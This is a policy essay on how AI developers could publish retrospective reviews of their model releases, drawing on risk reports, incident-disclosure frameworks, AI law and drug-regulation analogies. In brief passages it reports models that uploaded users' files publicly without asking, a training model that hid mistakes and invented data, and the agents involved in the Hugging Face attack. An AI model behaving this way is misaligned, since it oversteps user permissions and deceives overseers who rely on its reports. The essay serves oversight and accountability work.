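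OpenAI described the warning it had received and overruled, so outsiders can judge the decision by what the company knew at the time, but they can't judge the harm. Some users had received the update while others kept the old version, which gave OpenAI the comparison group that most evaluations lack. It published only that users with the update had responded well, and did not estimate how the update affected people in distress.

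Anthropic came closer to measuring exposure in a September 2025 analysis of three technical faults that had made Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The counterfactual was unusually clear because it was the same model working properly. Anthropic did not estimate how much the bad answers harmed its users.

### Usage studies

Anthropic's Clio system automatically groups conversations by topic, so staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. The company used it for its Economic Index, first published in February 2025, which sorted about a million conversations by type of work. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 37 percent of them. In September 2025, OpenAI and academic economists published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which found that more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work.

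Such figures can correct estimates of benefits. For example, an evaluator who counted only productivity at work would miss most of what people do with ChatGPT. The figures do not show what people would have done without the model, but developers could ask a sample of users.

### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report as a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, and covered the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer. It found a very low but not fully negligible risk of such models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

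Full reports followed in February and August 2026. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its case on misalignment consists of numbered claims, each with its own evidence, so a critic can challenge a particular claim. One claim is that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm from customers' use of Anthropic's models is unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. If that is right, releasing a model adds relatively little to this risk once Anthropic's staff are using it.

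The August report also discloses mistakes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these include training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and, in one case, running agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The August report's section on benefits covers the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, not those of any particular release.

Risk reports estimate how much risk a developer's models pose, but an evaluator needs to know how much of that risk a particular release added. Suppose a developer reports a 0.5 percent chance that its models will contribute to a catastrophe, and would have put it at 0.4 percent if it had kept its newest model for internal use. The release accounts for at most 0.1 percentage points of the developer's own risk, and for less if a rival would soon have offered an equivalent model. An evaluator cannot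 work out the release's share from the 0.5 percent figure alone.

Anthropic also calls some outcomes "unlikely" and others "somewhat unlikely", and nobody can score such phrases afterwards as they could a forecast of 10 percent. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

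### METR's reviews

METR has disagreed with parts of these reports, which is some evidence that its reviews are more than a formality. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

METR looked at the same subject again in the August edition, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

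A separate review in October covered misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public edition led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

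That last finding is a good argument for outside review, because people who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. If the risk is low mainly because of limited ability, the finding also offers little reassurance about more capable models.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw far more for the assessments it published in November, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. Anthropic redacted so much of the assessment of its pace that METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least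 see where they have to take METR's word.

### OpenAI's misalignment reports

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI adopted a procedure for telling the public when its models misbehave. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. The company adopted it voluntarily. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

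- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is twelve business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, publication takes longer. These are generally complex cases that involve third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

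OpenAI decides which cases qualify. Employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, so the final decision stays inside the company. The framework favours disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain, and OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a month with few or no reports means that the models behaved well or that reviewers judged several cases not worth reporting.

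A publication deadline also cannot make anyone notice a problem sooner. In one of the first six cases, models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, in October 2025 and again in January 2026. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026, eleven months after the first upload.

The six reports contain almost no information about the effects of release. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) notes that all of them concern unreleased research models or training runs. In one case, a model in training added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. This is useful evidence about the risks of training and internal use, but an evaluator would need similar reports on released models to learn whether the same behavior reached customers.

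OpenAI had promised the framework after a separate incident became public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about that incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the two cases differed because only the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company. It had treated the other incident as closer to a research finding.

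### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

In late August, OpenAI and a group of outsiders each published an account of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI investigated its own conduct. The outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came from two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They were more independent than OpenAI's own staff, but they needed the company's permission to see anything, and it could redact their report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

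The outside investigators also appear to have revealed more than OpenAI did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found only one key piece of new information in OpenAI's report, which otherwise mostly confirmed what people already knew. Mowshowitz, who had long warned of such behaviour, found the outside investigators' evidence about how the agents had behaved more alarming than expected.

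Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with good practical steps to improve its training, supervision and incident response, but saw a clear lack of self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture. This is one critic's opinion. The outside investigators can't fully make up for the omission, because they set out to understand the agents rather than the managers. Investigating the managers would have required different evidence, such as internal messages and interviews about who approved what.

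### What developers leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of developers' reporting, and it covers much more than catastrophic risk. It examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 later sources. It scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of preparing data and moderating content. The study also included interviews with developers.

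Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Universities, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from, who moderates content, what a model cost and what infrastructure they trained it on. In the interviews, developers indicated they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

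Of the 183 later sources, 152 came entirely from third parties, and only 31 (17 percent) included developers' results for their own models. That share depends partly on how the researchers searched, so it does not measure how often developers follow up on a release.

Even complete reporting on all seven subjects would not show a release's net effect. Reuel and colleagues studied only properties of the models, and left out effects on society such as inequality, lost trust and the concentration of authority. A developer can measure a model's bias before anyone uses it, but someone would have to study a bank's decisions to find out whether that bias led the bank to reject good applicants.

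Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, has recommended ways to collect this kind of evidence. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, sets out four practices and reports how far developers had adopted them.

| Practice | What they found |
|---|---|
| Share information on how people use the model, such as use by country and industry | Little evidence of sharing, though Anthropic offered an early example |
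| Support research on indicators of its effects on labour, the environment and synthetic content | Mostly the work of universities and civil society |
| Report incidents and breaches of usage policies | Developers of closed models monitor for abuse but seldom share summaries |
| Share users' feedback | Developers collect it but rarely summarise it in public |

Pratt and Tanjaya attribute the low adoption partly to a lack of common standards, which lets each company say that the job belongs to another. The data are also scattered, because a model's developer may not see how people use an app built on it, while the app's owner may see this but be unable to share it for privacy or competitive reasons. Publishing evidence of harm can also attract lawsuits. For these reasons, they want policymakers to consider mandatory reporting where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

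They also concede that it may be impossible to attribute effects directly to a particular model, so their indicators are meant to reveal patterns rather than causes. An evaluator could still use monthly usage figures for each country to measure exposure, which is half of what an estimate like the one for Vioxx requires, and to find where a staggered rollout had created a comparison group.

### Legal duties in the European Union

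The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the rules took effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but not its rules for general-purpose models.

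The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

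A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for a first report after a developer learns of an incident: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI had said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed this code. But the code mainly covers incidents that do serious damage, and the reports go to authorities rather than the public. It would probably not have required OpenAI to disclose that a model had invented data during training.

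The code also comes closer than either state law to requiring a post-deployment review. Signatories must keep monitoring their models after release and, with some exceptions, send the AI Office an updated risk assessment of their most capable models at least every six months. These updates concern whether the risks are still acceptable, but need not cover benefits or what would have happened without the release, and the public sees at most a summary.

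### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it excludes very capable models trained with less computation. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

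Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year, but the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

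*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares such systems on seven features, including who reports to whom, whether harm must already have occurred and how authorities enforce reporting. OpenAI's voluntary framework and the laws differ on most of these features. OpenAI publishes cases that did little or no harm, but nobody can punish it for leaving one out. Governments can fine developers for failing to report, but they keep most of the reports they receive confidential.

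| | OpenAI's framework | EU Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | September 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The public | AI Office and national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
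| Retrospective assessment of net effect | No | No | No | No |

Most of the harms attributed to past releases would not trigger California's duty to report critical safety incidents. The state's definition mainly covers catastrophes, models that deceive their developer in ways that clearly raise catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ordinary fraud and the Grok images fall outside California's definition, and a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot probably does too. The EU's definition is broader. A developer that had reasonable grounds to suspect its model had contributed to a death would have to report it, and the Grok images might count as a breach of fundamental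 rights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices fit the European and Californian rules. It provides for risk assessment after deployment as well as before, using sources such as monitoring of released models and investigations of serious incidents. An evaluator could use the same records to estimate what a release had caused, but OpenAI collects them to decide whether its models are safe enough to keep offering. Neither the EU's rules nor the two state laws require OpenAI to add up a release's benefits, estimate when a rival would have released an equivalent model, or publish the result.

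## Should developers commit to reviewing their past releases?

There is a good case for developers to promise, before each major release, that they will publish a post-deployment review of what the release caused and whether earlier predictions held. But similar promises in other fields have a mixed record. Companies and governments often finish required reviews late, and researchers who depend on a company for access can reach misleading conclusions. Such a promise is much more useful if outsiders control the analysis and missing the deadline has consequences.

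### The case for a commitment

Developers hold most of the evidence, including usage records, dated launch plans and the results of giving an update to some users before others. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) observes that researchers and non-profits do most of the monitoring of released AI but have little access to company data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that cloud hosts also have relevant records.

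Developers also rarely score the forecasts they make before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes one that would have been worth scoring. Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters with strong track records how changes to the launch would affect the acceleration of the race between AI developers. The forecasters predicted that waiting six more months, or publicising the model more quietly, would reduce that acceleration. The system card gives neither their probabilities nor the indicators they were predicting, so outsiders can't check the forecast's accuracy.

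Promising to publish every review also limits selective publication. Suppose a developer reviews ten releases and finds that six did net good and four did net harm. If it decides what to publish after seeing the results, it might publish five of the favorable reviews and one of the unfavorable ones, and readers would think that 83 percent of its releases did good instead of 60 percent. If it had promised to publish all ten, readers would notice that four were missing. A fixed review date would also make staff test beliefs that suit the company, such as the distrust of rivals that Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a reason to maintain.

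### Objections and replies

A candid review could help someone sue the developer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists legal, financial and reputational risks among the reasons a company may hesitate to restrict a dangerous model after release. The same risks discourage a company from publishing a finding that its chatbot contributed to deaths. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but many admit the investigation that led to them. Legislators could stop a review's conclusions from being used against the developer in court while leaving the underlying facts available to victims. Until they do, this is a strong objection to reviewing deaths and injuries, but a much weaker one to reviewing whether a release sped up the AI race, which users could hardly sue over.

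Reviews could also reveal trade secrets. Stein and colleagues note that competitors can use figures on where people use AI to find customers. But such figures lose value with age, and a reviewer can read a launch plan without publishing it. Developers can therefore justify delaying or summarising some details, but not withholding the overall result.

Privacy is harder to protect when the harm is rare. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures to limit what they reveal about any one person. Noise of about 10 hardly matters in a count of 100,000 attempted frauds, but it makes a count of 5 deaths useless. To study deaths, reviewers would need exact records in a secure setting, and in many cases the users' consent.

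The worry that a review would help attackers is mostly about how much detail it would publish. A review has to report how much misuse occurred and how much of it depended on the model, but it doesn't have to explain how anyone got past the safeguards. Developers' threat reports already describe more of the methods than a review would need.

Cost is a weak objection for large developers. A $2 million review would cost 0.4 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, the level at which California's heaviest duties begin. Reviews would be a real burden for a small developer that releases a new model every few weeks, so the promise should cover only frontier models and major changes to them.

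The remaining objection is that developers would use reviews as advertising. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. A developer could produce a long and accurate review that compares its release with an alternative chosen to make the release look good. Recording the comparison before release would prevent some of this, and giving outsiders control of the analysis would prevent more. The objection is correct if the developer chooses the question, the measures and the reviewer.

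### Do required reviews get done?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company to keep studying a drug after approval. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 1,636 such studies open in September 2024, of which 30 percent were off schedule. It also reports that companies had fulfilled 35 percent of the 316 studies required in fiscal year 2018, and that another 24 percent were delayed. FDA had dropped 20 percent because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the company had withdrawn the drug.

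*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a more favourable result from researchers at the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science, who found that companies had completed 86.4 percent of 88 trials. Their sample covered only safety or effectiveness trials that the FDA assigned when it approved the drug, whereas the agency's figures include other kinds of study and requirements added later. Even in this sample, companies published results from a smaller share of the safety trials (75 percent) than of the effectiveness trials (94.4 percent). AI developers would be similarly tempted to publish findings about benefits more readily than findings about harm.

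Weak enforcement is part of the problem. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) found that 65 of 137 studies of drugs in children had been delayed. The FDA sent formal warnings about nine of the delayed studies, and seven of those were still delayed a median of 4.1 years later. The law lets the FDA fine companies for late studies in adults but not for late studies in children, and the agency can send these warnings only after a company misses the final deadline.

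Britain has had similar trouble reviewing its regulations on time. Many of them must by law be reviewed within five years, and the independent Regulatory Policy Committee checks these reviews. Its article *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021) reported that departments had finished 72 percent of reviews on time between 2016 and 2018 but fewer than 40 percent in the two years before the article, partly because of COVID-19.

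Publicity helped for a while. *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025) named the late departments, and several promised to catch up. The backlog fell from more than 80 reviews in April 2025 to 47 in December. It was still 47 the following May because new reviews were becoming overdue as fast as departments finished old ones (Regulatory Policy Committee, *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews*, 2026). The environment department had cut its backlog from ten to one, while the energy department had missed two deadlines it had set itself. *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations* (Gibson, 2026) put the total at 40 in November.

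*Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) reports that Australia completes close to 100 percent of its required reviews. The prime minister puts pressure on ministers whose reviews are late, and the duty to review mainly covers regulations with a large economic effect or a poor initial assessment. The paper attributes missed reviews in Britain to low priority, little political reward and fear of exposing old mistakes. AI companies have the same three problems, so a few reviews that the chief executive or board must answer for would probably achieve more than many routine ones.

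Finishing a review does not guarantee that anything changes. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which a review showed how to improve a regulation and the department did nothing. It proposes that every recommendation have a named person responsible, a plan and a timetable. Drug regulators can also be slow to act. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, the trial it had required found no benefit, but the agency did not withdraw approval until 2023.

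### Separating investigation from blame

Air-accident investigators encourage candour by leaving others to assign blame. Under international rules, their only purpose is to prevent accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board lets airlines and manufacturers send engineers to join an investigation but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Plaintiffs can't use the board's conclusions about an accident's cause in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. The board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, though the Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those it receives.

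Stein and colleagues cite research that found monitoring and investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests investigations help most where regulators and companies have the means to act on the findings.

This approach would suit AI incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, better than whole releases. A crash has a known time and place, and investigators can usually reconstruct what happened. A release may slightly raise the rate of fraud in a hundred countries, and no investigator can establish that from a single case. O'Brien and colleagues propose after-action reviews when a released model causes an incident, and developers could start with those while legislators decide how to protect broader reviews.

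### Reviews that companies commission or host

In 2018 Facebook hired BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The army there had driven out more than 700,000 Rohingya since August 2017, and United Nations investigators had criticised Facebook's role in spreading hatred. Facebook published BSR's report in November 2018 and agreed it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence.

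The assessment produced a public admission and a list of recommendations, which is more than AI developers have published about most of their releases. But it came after the worst violence, and BSR did not estimate how much of that violence would have happened without Facebook. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was also less open about a similar assessment for India, publishing only a short summary in 2022 and declining to release the rest.

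Meta gave outsiders a larger role in its studies of the 2020 US election. Seventeen academics designed experiments with Meta's staff and registered their analyses in advance. They took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the main papers, but Meta's staff handled the raw data. In one experiment, randomly chosen users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. The first results, published in July 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms, with no significant change in political polarisation.

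Michael Wagner, an academic invited to observe the project, judged the research rigorous but called it "independence by permission". Meta had set much of the agenda, and outsiders did not always know enough about its systems to ask the right questions.

Critics later found a flaw of this kind. In September 2024 a team led by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, during the experiment. The changes reduced the amount of untrustworthy news that users saw, so the control group was not using the ordinary algorithm, and the experiment could not show how that algorithm compared with a chronological feed. The academics replied that they had warned that results might differ at other times or with other algorithms.

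An AI developer could unintentionally distort a review by tightening its filters for everyone halfway through a comparison. Reviewers therefore need both the results and a dated record of every major change to the model and its safeguards.

### Who should do the review?

| Reviewer | What it can see | Main weakness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | All its own records | It judges its own decision | Supplying data and explaining what it knew |
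| An auditor it pays | Whatever the contract allows | It may want to be hired again | Checking that figures are accurate and complete |
| Independent researchers | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer can limit or end access | Choosing the methods and estimating effects |
| A public body | Whatever the law lets it demand, from several developers | It may be slow or lack technical staff | Combining data and enforcing deadlines |

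No reviewer is good enough alone. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to supply the records, independent researchers to analyze them, and a public body to choose the researchers and guarantee their access. Developers could pay into a common fund so that none pays its own reviewer. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives.

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that voluntary reviews can partly work, even though Anthropic controlled what METR saw and, in some cases, published. A developer could remove much of this weakness by signing away its veto before anyone knows the results, keeping it only for personal data, security details and a short list of trade secrets.

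### Effects that one developer can't see

Even an honest developer can't measure how much its releases sped up the AI race from its own records, because the evidence is in its rivals' plans. It also can't see what its users would have done with another model. Suppose a chatbot goes offline for an hour and its developer loses 1,000 conversations about fraud. If rivals' chatbots receive 700 extra conversations of the same kind in that hour, about 70 percent of the misuse moved elsewhere, but the developer sees only the 1,000 conversations it lost.

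A public body could combine such counts without passing them between companies. It could also ask every developer to submit its planned launch dates and testing periods every three months. Suppose three rivals plan to launch 10, 14 and 20 weeks after a given date. A competitor then releases a new model, and they launch after 7, 14 and 15 weeks. They appear to have launched three, zero and five weeks early. If their launches normally slip by two weeks, the better estimates are five, two and seven. Researchers would still need process tracing to establish why they hurried.

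Companies should not exchange such plans directly, because that could break competition law. Governments already have some of the powers needed to collect them. The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over confidential information for a study, and in January 2024 it used this power to examine AI partnerships involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company. Stein and colleagues suggest another model, a British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys.

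Until a public body does this, a developer's review should give a range for race acceleration and substitution, because the developer doesn't know enough to give a single figure. The review should also explain what evidence would narrow the range.

### A design for the commitment

Several existing proposals cover parts of such a review. Pratt and Tanjaya propose four practices, and as of November 2024 they had found no developer with tools for sharing usage logs with trusted outsiders. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* asks developers to publish how well their released models follow the rules written for them. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* argues for reporting harmful events to government, since tests before release can't reveal every risk. These proposals would supply much of the data for a review of net effect, which would also need a counterfactual and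 a comparison with earlier forecasts. A commitment to such a review could work as follows.

1. Before release, the developer records its forecasts as probabilities, along with the measures it will use and the results that would count as a failure. An outside body keeps a dated copy.
2. The developer names at least two counterfactuals: no release, and the best alternative that it considered and rejected.
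3. Reviews appear 6 and 24 months after release. Open-weight models get a further review after 48 months, because people may still be using them.
4. Independent researchers get secure access to the data and the right to publish their conclusions.
5. The review reports every measure on the original list, including those that showed no effect.
6. The developer responds to each finding before its next frontier release.

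Setting the pass marks early keeps people from choosing them to fit the results. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in high-stakes work, asks users to set minimum scores before testing. The paper acknowledges that its own trial skipped this step. With a minimum of 0.80 on every measure, the system it tested would have failed on two.

Developers might protect themselves by exaggerating every risk in their forecasts. Grading the forecasts with the Brier score discourages this. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A developer that believes a harm has a 10 percent chance can expect a score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 if it says so. If it says 30 percent, it can expect 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13. A developer would have to make many forecasts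 before its average score meant much.

Gibson and Kenche warn that an early review may assess how well people carried out a policy rather than what it achieved, and that a premature evaluation can be worse than none. The review at 6 months should therefore cover quick measures, such as known misuse, faults in safeguards and the arrival of rival models. The review at 24 months can estimate the net effect. If developers waited five years, as Britain does, most findings about a frontier model would come too late to use.

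A study that finds no statistically significant effect should report the range of effects that the data can't rule out. If that range is a change in the fraud rate of between −5 and +40 percent, the result is not statistically significant, but the model may still have increased fraud substantially.

The consequences of a bad or late review should be automatic where possible. If the measured harm exceeds the top of the forecast range, the developer could begin its next model with a staged release. If a review is more than three months late, the developer could hold its next frontier release until the review is published. A company can abandon a voluntary rule when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to slow down even if other developers didn't, so penalties would eventually have to come from law or from contracts with large customers.

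### A sample entry: GPT-4

The forecasts in OpenAI's system card make it possible to fill in part of a review of GPT-4, using only public information.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | GPT-4, 14 March 2023, as a hosted model |
| Counterfactual | The same model, released six months later |
| Forecast before release | A further six-month delay would reduce race acceleration (no probability published) |
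| Race acceleration after 6 months | Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales had risen from under $4 billion to $10.3 billion, but ChatGPT had also raised demand. Anthropic and Google opened their chatbots within a week of GPT-4, too soon for either launch to be a response to it |
| Rival models after 24 months | Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 offered comparable abilities after about 11 and 12 months |
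| Misuse and user harm | Unknown without OpenAI's records |
| Benefits | Unknown without a comparison with users of older models |
| Net effect | Undetermined |
| Action before the next release | Publish the forecasters' indicators and probabilities, and start recording the missing measures |

Rivals took about 11 months to match GPT-4, even though it was on sale for them to study and compete against. If OpenAI had kept it private for six months, they probably would not have matched it in that time. Nearly all the benefit and misuse that GPT-4 added in its first six months, beyond what older models already allowed, therefore came from releasing it then rather than six months later. OpenAI's usage records from those months would be the best place to start measuring both.
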